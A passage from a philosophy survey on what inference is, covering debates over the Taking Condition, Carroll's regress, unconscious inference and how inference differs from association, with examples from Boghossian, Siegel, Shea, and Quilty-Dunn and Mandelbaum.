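1. The Tortoise accepts (C): if A and B are true, then Z must be true. He now has three premises, and he has still not been told why he must accept Z if he accepts all three.
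2. He accepts (D): if A, B and C are true, then Z must be true. He now has four premises and the same complaint.
3. He accepts (E): if A, B, C and D are true, then Z must be true. This brings him to five premises, and he is no closer to Z.

The belief that the premises support the conclusion cannot be another premise that every thinker needs. If it were, the thinker would also have to believe that the enlarged set of premises supported the conclusion, and so on forever. McHugh and Way conclude that inference would then require either infinitely many premises or an infinite series of earlier inferences.

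A defender can reply that the belief about support enables the thinker to move from her premises to her conclusion without itself being a premise. The defender must then explain how the belief does this. It must do more than help cause the conclusion. In the example of the man who became so excited by the connection between heat and perspiring that he began to perspire, the belief helped cause his conclusion, but he did not infer it.

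McHugh and Way add a problem about justification. Suppose someone infers from the butler's fingerprints on the weapon that the butler did it. Her inference is presumably rational only if she rationally believes that the fingerprints support his guilt. We would normally expect her to have inferred this from some general principle about fingerprints and weapons. But that inference would require another rational belief about support. At some point she must have a rational belief about support that she did not infer, and it is hard to see where she could get it, because people do not perceive that one fact supports another the way they perceive a fingerprint.

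### Taking as following a rule

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian tried to do without the extra belief. He suggested that a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by applying a rule she accepts. In the rain example, the rule is modus ponens, which permits a move from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". Ulf Hlobil explains the appeal of this suggestion in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. Someone who follows a rule to do something in certain circumstances thereby treats those circumstances as a reason to do it, so taking might consist only in following the rule.

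But following a rule seems to involve inference. A cook follows the rule that she should salt the water when it boils. To apply it, she apparently has to infer that she should salt the water from two premises, that the rule tells her to salt it when it boils and that it is boiling. If all inference consists in following rules, this inference requires her to follow a further rule, about applying general instructions to particular cases. Applying that rule requires another inference, and so on without end. Wright traces the regress to the combination of two claims, that all inference is rule-following and that all rule-following involves inference. Together they make even the simplest inference a "supertask", with infinitely many steps to complete.

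Boghossian considered and rejected two ways out of the regress. The first is to treat following a rule as just having a disposition to behave in a certain way, but he thought that taking something to be the case must be more than manifesting a disposition. The second is to leave the application of the rule to a brain process that the thinker never notices. Conclusions would then simply pop into her mind. Being rational, she would have to ask whether to endorse them, and she could answer only by reasoning, which would start the regress again. Wright agrees that moving the process into the brain does not help, since a brain cannot complete infinitely many steps either. Boghossian concluded that we must either accept that rule-following cannot be analysed in other terms or give up the ordinary notion of a person's reasoning.

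By 2018 Boghossian had become more hopeful. He now separates the problem of how a thinker comes to take her premises as support from the problem of how this leads her to the conclusion. He addresses the first by appealing to intuition, a vivid intellectual impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion is true as well. On this view, taking is not quite belief, because nobody can acquire the most basic takings by inference or from someone else's word.

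To explain how taking the premises as support leads to the conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general intention controls each stroke without her having to reason from it while the ball is in the air.

Wright had already posed a dilemma for any such account. If the thinker's taking is general, covering every inference of a certain form, she must apply it to the case at hand, and this looks like an inference. If it concerns only the case at hand, she needs a new taking for each of the countless inferences she can make, and she could hardly produce them all without inferring them from something general. The one escape he sees is that a state might control what a thinker does, in line with its content, without her having to reason from it. The tennis player's intention seems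 to be such a state. But then some rational transitions occur without a further taking to govern them, and Wright asks why ordinary inferences could not be transitions of this kind. Perhaps a belief about rain can guide someone to a conclusion in the same way that the intention guides a stroke.

### Taking as a seeming

Elijah Chudnoff, in *Inferential Seemings*, starts from an experience that anyone who has studied mathematics will recognise. Suppose we want to know how many groups of 3 can be chosen from 10 people. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to list three of them in order. Each group appears in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders, so there are 720 ÷ 6 = 120 groups. In general, there are *n*(*n* − 1) … (*n* − *r* + 1) ordered lists of *r* things from *n*, and we divide by *r*! because that is how many times the lists repeat each group. Textbooks then tend to announce that the answer is

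*n*! / ((*n* − *r*)! *r*!)

without explaining where the (*n* − *r*)! came from.

A student may accept the formula at this point just to keep up. Or she may work out that *n*! multiplies every number from *n* down to 1, so dividing it by (*n* − *r*)! cancels the numbers from *n* − *r* down and leaves the product she started with. (For 10 and 3, dividing 10! by 7! leaves 10 × 9 × 8.) She then sees how the formula follows. Chudnoff calls this experience an inferential seeming, and he defends the view that having one can constitute taking the premises to support the conclusion.

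According to Chudnoff, if the student accepts the formula because she sees how it follows, her belief rests on the premises' support alone. If she had accepted it to keep up, her belief would plausibly have rested partly on trust in the textbook. Chudnoff's account offers an answer to Carroll, since the seeming lets her use her premises without adding another. The seeming also gives her some justification for believing that the premises support the formula, even if she never forms that belief.

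An inferential seeming does not make the conclusion itself look true. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 3 people from 10, and also 120 ways to choose 7. A reasoner could derive this match from the formula by algebra without finding it obvious. But if she notices that picking 7 people to include is the same as picking 3 to leave out, she can see directly that the numbers must match. Chudnoff counts this as an intuition of the conclusion, not an inferential seeming.

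Chudnoff is more optimistic about introspection than Boghossian, because he thinks people can introspect inferential seemings. But he also says that someone can have an inferential seeming without drawing the conclusion. Somebody might call the student's name just as she sees how the formula follows, and she might never accept it. So even if she is certain that she saw how a conclusion followed, this does not establish that she believes it for that reason, any more than it did for Lehrer's lawyer. The seeming also does not show that the argument was good, since Chudnoff allows that a bad argument can produce one too. In that case, her belief rests on premises that do not support it.

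McHugh and Way grant that intuitions have an advantage over beliefs, because an intuition can arguably justify something without needing justification itself. They doubt that appealing to intuitions solves the other problems. A thinker who has the intuition that her premises support her conclusion would still seem to need the concept of support, and we still lack an explanation of how the intuition leads her to draw the conclusion.

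### Is the condition needed?

Wright would drop the Taking Condition. On what he calls the Simple Proposal, a person infers a conclusion from premises when she accepts the premises and moves to accept the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. He compares inference with ordinary action. If a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge, her desire and belief fully explain why she went. We need not add that she recognised them as good reasons for going. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

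The comparison also suggests a different role for rules such as modus ponens. People generally do what they believe will satisfy their desires, unless they have a stronger reason not to, but they do not consult this as a rule. If someone almost never acted on her supposed beliefs and desires, though free to do so, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Wright thinks that the basic rules of inference are similar, in that a creature must largely conform to them to have beliefs at all.

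Wright admits that this does not fit bad reasoning very well. Many people regularly reason from "if *p* then *q*" and "not *p*" to "not *q*", which is a fallacy, and nobody needs to reason fallaciously to have beliefs. So we still need to know what makes the premises the thinker's actual reasons in such a case, and Wright offers no analysis of acting for a reason. The Simple Proposal also removes the role that the Taking Condition seemed to give introspection. Wright treats a thinker's judgment about her own reasons as very good evidence of what they are, but the proposal does not explain why it should be.

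McHugh and Way find no argument for the condition strong enough to outweigh its problems. One argument starts from the fact that nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, without a proof. Boghossian explains this by saying that nobody could take the axioms to support the theorem directly. McHugh and Way reply that this inability needs explaining just as much. If the explanation is that there are limits to how irrational people can be, it also explains why nobody could make the inference, without any mention of taking.

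Boghossian also uses taking to distinguish deductive reasoners, who take their premises to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive reasoners, who take them only to make it likely. But McHugh and Way point out that people can reason without having any view about which kind of reasoning they are doing. Boghossian asks what words like "so" and "therefore" could signify if not that the speaker takes her conclusion to be justified. McHugh and Way suggest that they may merely mark that she is making an inference.

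McHugh and Way accept that inferring is something people do, and that they do it with an aim. They deny that a thinker must therefore believe that each step will serve her aim. If she had to, she would need to reason about means and ends before every inference, and since that reasoning would also have an aim, she would need to reason before it too. Taking the premises to support the conclusion rules out the depressive's case only if the taking influences the conclusion in the right way. Once we can say what the right way is, McHugh and Way expect that we can describe how the premises themselves must influence the conclusion, without appealing to taking.

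They still accept a weaker version of the view. Someone who sits down on a chair treats it as strong enough to hold her, even if she never thinks about its strength. Similarly, someone who makes an inference treats her premises as supporting her conclusion, and this commits her to their supporting it. But introspection will not find a commitment the way it might find a thought. She can work out what her inference commits her to only if she already knows that she made it.

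### "*p*, so *q*, but *p* does not support *q*"

Hlobil thinks the Taking Condition points to something real but misdescribes it. Someone who says, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet," sounds as though she has contradicted herself. Hlobil claims that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to make an inference while judging that it is not a good one. He means this to apply only to single steps, because someone who has worked through a very long proof can sensibly suspect she went wrong somewhere.

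This is puzzling, because an inference seems to be something a person does, not something she claims. Its premises and conclusion can contradict other statements, but it is not obvious how the act of moving from one to the other could. Hlobil suspects that the Taking Condition seems plausible because of this puzzle. When we try to imagine someone who infers without taking her premises to support her conclusion, we end up imagining someone who could say the absurd sentence. He proposes that we judge theories of inference by whether they explain why that sentence is absurd.

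The existing theories do poorly by this test. Boghossian can say that it is irrational to follow a rule one thinks mistaken, but he cannot explain why if rule-following has no analysis. Wright can say that it is irrational to act for a reason one thinks bad, but he cannot explain why either. John Broome holds that a reasoner is disposed to draw the conclusion and to find that doing so seems right. But a claim can seem right to someone who knows it is false, without any irrationality. It seems to Hlobil, for example, that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, though he knows that the two sets are the same size. Hlobil has no explanation of his own.

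McHugh and Way doubt that taking is needed to explain the absurdity. It would be just as odd to say, "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is." Yet believing something cannot require also believing that one has a reason for it, or nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. They think both remarks are odd simply because each expresses irrationality. They may be right, but Hlobil wanted to know what makes the combination irrational when an act of inferring has no content of its own to conflict with the judgment.

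Whatever its explanation, the absurdity suggests a way to check for inference. The man who slipped on the pavement can easily agree that his being late is no evidence of birds. It is harder for the woman to agree that the rain is no evidence of wet streets while still concluding from it that they are wet. If a person can comfortably deny that one of her beliefs supports another, she probably did not infer the second from the first. Discomfort is weaker evidence that she did, because someone who only thought she had made the inference would feel it too.

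### Children and animals

Small children seem to make inferences before they could have any idea of evidence or support. In an example of Boghossian's, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, reasons that she would not have left it where she was hiding, and runs to look elsewhere. Kornblith argues that some animals reason as well. The piping plover, a shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but it stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless.

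Boghossian treats children and the plover differently. Children use "so" early, and he conjectures that they acquire a general notion of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. He says that he does not know the empirical research on this. He excludes the plover because inference, as he understands it, requires control over what one concludes, and he doubts that other animals have such control. His view is consistent, but it gives a reader who already thought that the plover reasons little cause to change her mind. The Taking Condition would be easier to defend if a creature could have some appreciation that a conclusion follows without a concept of following.

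### Taking as a feeling

Nicholas Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, describes an appreciation of this sort. Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Some of it consists of thoughts about one's own mind, but some works through simpler signals, such as a feeling of confidence, which require no concept of belief or evidence. Shea proposes that moving from one conscious thought to another in reasoning produces a feeling of reliability or unreliability. He takes no position on whether this feeling is part of what makes a transition an inference, so his proposal could be true even if the Taking Condition is false.

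Shea relies on research into other mental processes. In one kind of experiment, participants watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether most are drifting left or right, and report their confidence. Their confidence predicts fairly well whether they are correct, though rewards also affect it, and researchers can alter it by interfering with the brain mechanisms involved. Confidence also influences whether participants will pay for more information. People often feel that they know something before they can recall it, and this feeling predicts whether they will recall it accurately. Researchers have found similar monitoring in infants, monkeys and rats, though Shea notes that nobody has firmly established that it works through feelings, particularly in animals.

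The studies of reasoning come closest to what he needs. Psychologists give people a problem and measure how right their answer feels by asking them, by recording changes in the electrical conductance of their skin, or by seeing whether they take an opportunity to reconsider. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked how much the ball costs. Most people immediately think of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, since a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. The more strongly a person's first answer feels right, the less she thinks about it afterwards.

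This feeling is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. It depends largely on how easily the answer came, and also on how familiar it is and how many other people would give it. People get the bat and ball problem wrong because the wrong answer comes so easily. But logic also has some influence on the feeling. When the intuitive answer conflicts with what logically follows, people show signs of registering the conflict, and they tend to feel more confident in a conclusion if they reached it by a valid inference.

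These findings about reasoning all concern how people feel about a conclusion. Shea's feeling of reliability is about the step that leads to the conclusion, and he infers that it exists partly from how different steps strike us. For example, if any card that is green at the top is red at the bottom, and this card is green at the top, then it is red at the bottom. If any card that is blue at the top is yellow at the bottom, and this card is not yellow at the bottom, then it is not blue at the top. Both inferences are valid, but most people find the first smoother and more obviously right. Shea acknowledges that research has focused on conclusions, so the evidence makes his proposal plausible but does not test it directly.

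Shea suggests that experience trains the feeling. A pattern of inference comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or failed plans, or if other people react badly to it. Before they study logic, most students are willing to infer from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" that it rained. Such reasoning often leads to the truth in everyday life, so students have had few occasions to feel that it is wrong, but it fails when street-cleaners have wet the streets. With practice and correction, students find this step less natural, and Shea thinks it very likely that their feelings about it change as well. Even experts start out with misleading feelings. For example, it seems safe to assume that for any description there is a set of all the things that fit it, until one learns that this assumption leads to contradictions.

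On this account, entertaining the premises triggers both a tendency to draw the conclusion and the feeling. The feeling does not give rise to the inference, but it affects whether the thinker goes ahead, how confident she is and whether she stops to reflect. This is a smaller role than the "because" in the Taking Condition requires. Shea also allows that a person can draw a conclusion while feeling that it does not follow, so the lack of a feeling of high reliability would not prove that she had made no inference. If there are unconscious inferences, they come with no such feeling.

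A person also cannot use the feeling to identify which of her beliefs served as premises, because two quite different forms of inference will produce the same feeling if they seem equally reliable to her. Turri's butcher might feel entirely secure about the weight of the meat without knowing whether he had relied on his eye or on the scale.

The feeling also may not separate inferences from associations. It depends heavily on how easily a thought comes, and habit makes associations come easily. The depressive has presumably gone from thinking of his own fun to thinking of the world's suffering hundreds of times, so we might expect the step to feel reliable to him by now. Shea could reply that ease is only one influence and that other people's baffled reactions should have taught the depressive to feel differently. But someone whose friends shared his outlook wouldn't learn this from them.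 These feelings would give a reasoner a signal about her own inferences that required no theory or concept of evidence, but she would sometimes feel sure of a step that was only a habit and uneasy about one she had reasoned through correctly.

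## The view that inference needs no self-awareness

In *Inference without Reckoning*, Susanna Siegel argues that people often infer things without knowing what they are responding to or being able to find out by reflection. Boghossian's view, by contrast, implies that a person who infers something can always become aware of why she reached her conclusion. In *Inferential Transitions*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2017) draw on psychology to reach a view similar to Siegel's. They treat unconscious inferences as no less central than conscious ones, and they define inference by how the mind gets from one thought to the next.

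### The postal clerk and the pizza

In Siegel's main example, a customer waiting in line at a post office listens to the clerk chat with the person ahead of her, and it strikes her that the clerk is kind. She is responding to a combination of what the clerk says, the clerk's friendly and forthright manner, facial expressions and tone of voice, and the way the clerk handles the packages. But she could not say what gave her this thought, or state any generalisation that links such things with kindness. Siegel assumes that the customer does not perceive the kindness itself, because if she did, she would only be accepting what she perceived.

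Her other example is about a man who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza. Tonight he suddenly wants no more after one slice. Struck by this, he concludes that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, he is responding to four things:

- the pepperoni tastes very salty to him;
- it looks greasy;
- it reminds him of someone he dislikes, who he recently learned loves pepperoni;
- he has suddenly felt the force of moral arguments against eating meat.

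He is not consciously thinking about any of these, and he has not classified the pizza as too salty or too greasy. But his aversion would weaken, and so would his conclusion, if the next bites were less salty, the apparent grease turned out to be glare from the lights, his enemy had given up pepperoni and the moral arguments did not move him.

Siegel distinguishes two kinds of unawareness in such cases. A person has *premise-state unawareness* if she is not aware, and cannot become aware by reflection, that she has registered certain features and attributed them to the thing she is judging. She has *response-unawareness* if she is not aware, and cannot become aware by reflection, that she reached her conclusion because she responded to those features. The customer may know that she noticed the clerk's friendly manner, but not that this is why she thinks the clerk is kind. The man may not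 realise that the pepperoni has brought his enemy to mind, in which case he also cannot know that he is responding to it. Anyone with premise-state unawareness therefore also has response-unawareness.

The reverse does not hold. Turri's butcher is aware of both the meat and the reading on the scale, but he may not know which one led to his judgment.

### Why Siegel counts these cases as inference

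According to Siegel, inference is distinctive because the conclusion's justification depends on the justification of whatever the person drew it from. Suppose a customer judges that a clerk is kind because she handles packages gently. If the clerk does this out of habit, with no thought for the people who send them, the customer has judged on poor grounds. But the customer may have good reason to treat that manner as a sign of kindness. An enemy's tastes are a bad reason to think badly of a pizza, while its salt and grease are perhaps better ones. In each case, the conclusion is better or worse justified because of what the person responded to, whether or not she knows what it was.

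Like Audi, Siegel holds that people can make an inference without rehearsing it. Someone walking in the rain sees a puddle, thinks it is too wide to jump, and walks around it. If excessive fear has led her to underestimate how far she can jump, her conclusion is ill-founded. Spelling out her reasoning would not have made it any better founded.

Boghossian could treat the customer's judgment as he treats the sudden thought about Joe and Jerome, as an intuition caused by past experience. Declan Smithies gives a good reply in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. Rain is forecast, and someone goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel their bike ride. She wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel. She knows this only because she already knew the forecast and how her friend reacts to rain. If those beliefs had merely caused the new one, it would not matter whether they amounted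 to knowledge. The example does not fully support Siegel's conclusion, because this person can recall her premises when she asks herself how she knows, while the customer at the post office can't. But if the customer had misheard the clerk's tone of voice, her judgment would be worse, even if she could never trace the judgment to the tone.

### Taking without awareness

Someone could accept Siegel's cases, give up the self-awareness condition and still keep the Taking Condition. The customer would then take the clerk's manner to support her conclusion without knowing that she does. Siegel calls this state "reckoning" and argues that the combination is unstable.

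Suppose the customer concludes that the clerk is kind because she takes something to support this. If she cannot know why she reached her conclusion, she could not correctly give this explanation herself, so the "because" can only mean that her state of taking something to support the conclusion caused her to reach it. Siegel then considers what such a state could represent.

The customer might represent only that the clerk has *some* features that show she is kind, which Siegel calls reckoning *de dicto*. She may well think this, since she might say that she can't put her finger on it but the clerk seems kind. But she is responding to particular features, such as the clerk's tone of voice. These explain both her conclusion and her vague sense that something supports it, so the vague sense does not lead her to the conclusion.

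Alternatively, the state might be about those features, representing that manner and that tone of voice as indicating kindness. This is reckoning *de re*, and it is specific enough to cause the conclusion. But the customer must also be unable to discover the state by reflection, and Siegel finds it hard to say what such a state would add, since the customer is already responding to the features. A reasoner who is aware of taking her premises as support at least knows what she is responding to, an advantage that a hidden state does not give her. Carroll's regress also arises for hidden states as much as for conscious ones.

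This argument gives us reason to think that hidden taking serves no purpose, not that it is impossible. Siegel assumes that the wish for self-awareness motivates the Taking Condition, but Boghossian also wants the condition in order to distinguish inference from association. Smithies doubts that it can distinguish them. Suppose the depressive takes his fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He has plainly not inferred that he is the King of Spain. Smithies argues that the same is true if the association happens to produce the belief about suffering instead. The depressive then takes his premise to support his conclusion and believes the conclusion as a result, but he has still reached it only by association.

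In her replies to critics of her book *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel discusses a less demanding kind of hidden taking proposed by Errol Lord. Lord suggests that a reasoner need only conceive of her premise as supporting her conclusion in the way a dog conceives of the world as Newtonian, by expecting objects to move as Newton's laws predict. Siegel answers that the dog's expectations fit just as well with a theory on which a watchful god moves the objects. Similarly, a person's step from one thought to another would fit many conceptions besides support. For example, she might be trying out the second thought to see what things are like if it is true.

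### Inferring as a way of responding

Siegel proposes that to infer is to reach a conclusion by responding in a distinctive way to information one already has. She tries to clarify this response by contrasting it with other things that can happen between one thought and another, rather than by analysing it into simpler parts.

A woman looks for her passport in three rooms and then comes to believe that it is nowhere else in the house. Her belief might simply have arisen after the search, without being a response to what she found. Siegel calls this "mental jogging", a phrase she borrows from Broome. She finds a harmful form of it in a virtual reality experiment in which participants had to pick out the tall yellow blocks from a moving belt. Some blocks shrank after being picked up, and many participants still put them with the tall ones, though they were looking straight at them. If these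 participants had taken in the new size, their belief that the blocks were tall bypassed that information. Someone who took account of the new size and concluded that the block was still tall would instead have made a poor inference.

In other cases a person responds without inferring. Noticing at dusk that the sky is growing dark may remind someone to buy lightbulbs, because she associates darkness with light. Siegel says that this person is responding to the concept of darkness, not to the information that it is dark. A belief may also direct attention. Someone who believes there are pelicans nearby will look out for them, and so will come to believe she is seeing one. But she would normally believe this on seeing the bird, whatever she had thought beforehand.

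Boghossian might object that without a state of taking, the mind is merely caused to move from one state to another. Siegel replies that there is a third possibility, in which a person acknowledges that her information supports a conclusion simply by responding to that information as she does. She compares this with finding a joke funny and with indignation, which can be fitting even when the person cannot say what provoked it. These comparisons make it easier to believe that a person can respond intelligently without knowing the grounds for her response. But they don't explain what makes a response inferential, and Siegel's contrasts mostly show what an inferential response is not.

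### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to say what it is. They set aside the question of how inference justifies beliefs and look for a kind of mental process that psychology could study. They call its basic form a *bare inferential transition*. A move from one mental state to another is a bare inferential transition if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they are built up from separate parts, as sentences are.
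2. A rule built into the architecture of the mind leads from states with the structure of the first to states with the structure of the second.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

The sentence "Bertha is a brown cow" has "cow" as a part, so a rule can use that part to produce "Bertha is a cow". A picture of a brown cow has no part that stands only for being a cow. The relevant rules are logical, which means they apply to thoughts because of how the thoughts are structured, whatever they are about. Modus ponens, for example, applies equally to thoughts about wax apples and thoughts about cancelled games.

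A rule is built into the mind's architecture if having thoughts that fit the first half of the rule always leads to a thought that fits the second half, unless something interferes. The thinker does not have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress never starts. The interference must come from below the level of beliefs and desires, as it does with memory limits or a blow to the head. A person cannot block the step just because she would dislike the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine someone with an unimpaired mind who attends closely to *p* and to "if *p* then *q*" and decides not to conclude *q*.

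Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a built-in rule already gives the thinker an implicit form of taking, because she reaches her conclusion as a result of having the rule. For an explicit form they introduce *rich inferential transitions*, which are bare inferential transitions that the person is also disposed to endorse. For example, a logician might hold a theory that implies that modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still follows the rule, so when she thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, she finds herself thinking that apples are coloured. But she would reject the step if she considered it. Most people would accept it, and on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view this means that they are disposed to think "apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured". Their transition is therefore rich and the logician's is only bare, though neither need be conscious.

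### From "it rained" to "the streets are wet"

An association is a link that conditioning creates between two thoughts or concepts, so that one prompts the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish it from inference partly by what it takes to change each. Evidence changes what a person infers but does not break an association. To break one, an experimenter has to repeatedly present each item without the other, or train the person to link the items with something else.

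Suppose three women wake up, recall that it rained last night and think that the streets are wet. The first has experienced rain and wet streets together so often that the thought of one prompts the thought of the other. The second believes that if it rained, the streets are wet, and reaches the conclusion by modus ponens. The third has a built-in routine that leads from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" and does nothing else. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention such a routine to show that a step can follow a rule without being an inference, since this rule is about rain and not about the structure of thoughts.

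| Change | Association | Inference | Built-in routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the city has put a roof over the streets | The thought still comes, though she may reject it | She stops drawing the conclusion | The thought still comes, though she may reject it |
| She often hears of rain and of wet streets separately, in sentences that tell her nothing about the weather | The link weakens | No effect | No effect |
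| She learns that if it rained, the match is off | No new thought | She concludes that the match is off | No new thought |
| She learns that it did not rain | The mention of rain may still prompt the thought | She loses her premise | Nothing sets the routine off |

If anyone asked the three women why they thought the streets were wet, all of them might say that it had rained.

In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer doubts that this example separates inference from association. How strongly rain supports the conclusion that the streets are wet depends on how often streets are wet when it rains. The strength of the association depends on the same frequency, as far as the person has observed it. Kiefer suggests that simple inductive inferences may therefore be no different from associations. Seeing dry streets on rainy days would affect both, because it would weaken the association and also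 be evidence against the conditional. The second row of the table therefore needs sentences that carry no such evidence. But a single piece of news, such as the news about the roof, can still end the inference, while an association that took years to form would survive it.

### Does the view let in too much?

If inference needs no awareness, something else must distinguish it from other things the body does well or badly. Boghossian's example of digestion is easy to exclude because digestion neither responds to information nor operates on anything structured like a sentence. The early stages of vision are harder to exclude because they process information according to rules. Siegel simply restricts her account to transitions that reflect well or badly on a person's rationality, which excludes early visual states that have no power to justify beliefs.

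In *Non-Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give a less stipulative answer. Suppose the visual system combines representations of an object's colour and shape to represent a red square. They argue that if these representations are like pictures, this is not a genuine inference, even though it resembles the logical step from "it is red" and "it is square" to "it is red and square". A picture-like representation of a red square has no separate part for redness, so the rule that produces it must be about colours and shapes, whereas a logical rule is not about anything in particular. They leave it to experiment whether other perceptual processes are genuine inferences.

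Philosophers have challenged this boundary in opposing ways. Kiefer denies that inference needs sentence-like structure and argues that perception literally is inference. Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, hold that a self-contained visual process involves no inference, because an inference needs someone to draw it, and in this case that would have to be a little person inside the perceiver. But one of their requirements for inference is a broad version of the Taking Condition, which neither Siegel nor Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept.

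Peter Railton raises a different worry, that Siegel's account would count reinforcement learning as inference. A rat that has learned by repetition to run to one spot in a maze will keep going there after someone moves the cheese, until it is retrained. A rat that climbs out and runs across the top of the maze to reach the cheese seems to have worked something out from a mental map. Siegel agrees that only the second rat infers, and says that her notion of a distinctive response already contains the difference. Her reply is consistent, but it would not help anyone decide whether a new case is more like the first rat or the second.

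Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules may instead exclude some genuine inferences. They explain mistakes in inference either as breakdowns or as associations that look like inferences. Students who regularly conclude from wet streets that it rained do not seem to be suffering a breakdown. Perhaps the students are reasoning about what is likely. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hope to extend their account to probabilities, but only sketch how.

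### What becomes of responsibility

Boghossian's strongest reason for thinking that a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion was that we hold people responsible for how they reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not try to account for this responsibility, since their theory is purely descriptive. They accept that people decide what to think about and how much attention to give it, but deny that moving from premises to conclusion is an intentional act.

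Smithies replies that we also blame people who refuse without good reason to believe their eyes, although believing one's eyes involves no inference. If responsibility showed that inferring is a mental action, it would show the same about every belief held for a reason, which he argues leads to a regress. He suggests that responsibility depends on being *able* to reflect on one's reasons and correct oneself. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" has made an inference, but nobody would hold her responsible for it, because she does not yet have this ability.

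On this view, adults are still answerable for most of their inferences, including those they make without reflection. The customer at the post office is a harder case because she may not know that she relied on the clerk's tone of voice. She can then reconsider whether the clerk is kind, but not whether tone of voice is a good sign of kindness. Siegel can still say that her judgment reflects well or badly on her, just as misplaced anger reflects badly on someone who can't explain it, but this is a weaker kind of responsibility than Boghossian had in mind.

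### Finding out by experiment

On these accounts, whether a step in thought was an inference depends on how the mind produced it. Experiments can investigate that process, and the person's own report is only one piece of evidence about it, which may be wrong.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues. Participants read a conditional such as "If there is a 3, then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds. A 3 then appeared for a twentieth of a second, masked by other images so that participants were not aware of it. This made the conclusion, 8, easier for them to process, but a hidden 8 did not make 3 easier to process. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that associations run equally well in both directions, so they take the result as evidence of unconscious modus ponens. According to Kiefer's paper, however, connections between brain cells can strengthen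 in only one direction. Reading the conditional might therefore have set up a one-way association from 3 to 8.

Their other main example is less open to this objection. People who endure a harsh initiation to join a group tend to like the group more than those who got in easily. If association were responsible, they should like it less, because they would associate the group with an unpleasant experience. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that a new fraternity member unconsciously reasons that he would be stupid to go through all that for a mediocre group, that he is not stupid, and that the group must therefore be excellent. If so, the effect should disappear in people who don't believe one of the premises. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that it does disappear in people who think they are stupid or whose self-esteem has fallen. A fraternity member would presumably never mention this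 reasoning if asked why he liked his fraternity.

A similar test could settle whether the customer at the post office made an inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. On their view, she made one only if she had some thought, conscious or not, that linked the clerk's manner with kindness. If she learned that the post office trains its staff to talk to everyone that way, and at once became less sure that the clerk was kind, this would suggest an inference. If the impression faded only after she had met many friendly clerks who were not kind, it would look more like an association. Changing the clerk's tone of voice would not settle the matter, since this could alter her judgment in either case.

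Introspection has a somewhat larger role in rich transitions, because a person can ask herself whether she would endorse a step. But she might equally endorse a step she had made by association, as the first of the three women would if asked about the rain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that enough repetition can turn an inference into an association. A person who once inferred from apples being red that they are coloured may now move from one thought to the other by habit, and the step will still feel to her like an inference.

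## The view that a reasoner's own account helps settle what it inferred

Some philosophers think that what a belief rests on depends partly on what the believer counts as her reason for it. When she sincerely answers the question "Why do you believe that?", she can therefore help to make her answer true. If inference is instead whatever process produced the conclusion, she is guessing at a cause and may be wrong. Their view gives people more authority over their own reasons than any other, but they disagree about how large a role causation must also play. Much of the argument concerns the case of the lawyer who trusts the cards.

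### The lawyer and the cards

In an example from Keith Lehrer, a lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading, and only afterwards finds an argument that proves it. The client has committed seven other murders, and everyone else assumes that he committed this one too. The lawyer knows that if he lost his faith in the cards, public opinion would sway him so strongly that he could no longer see what the evidence proves.

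Lehrer's argument against causal accounts starts from the claim that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Nobody can know this from tarot cards, so his belief must rest on the evidence, even though the evidence neither produced nor sustains it. If Lehrer is right, the lawyer gives his real reason when he cites the evidence in court, and a full causal history of his belief would omit that reason.

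Defenders of causal accounts usually deny that the lawyer knows. They compare him to the juror who trusts a coin toss, since his belief, like hers, only happens to agree with good evidence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the lawyer understands his evidence and would defend it. Other critics doubt that anyone could be in his position. They argue that anyone who sees that a proof works is convinced by it, so if the proof doesn't convince him, he hasn't really understood it. Alternatively, the evidence may have convinced him as soon as he understood it, though he can admit this to himself only because of his faith in the cards. The evidence would then be a cause of his belief after all.

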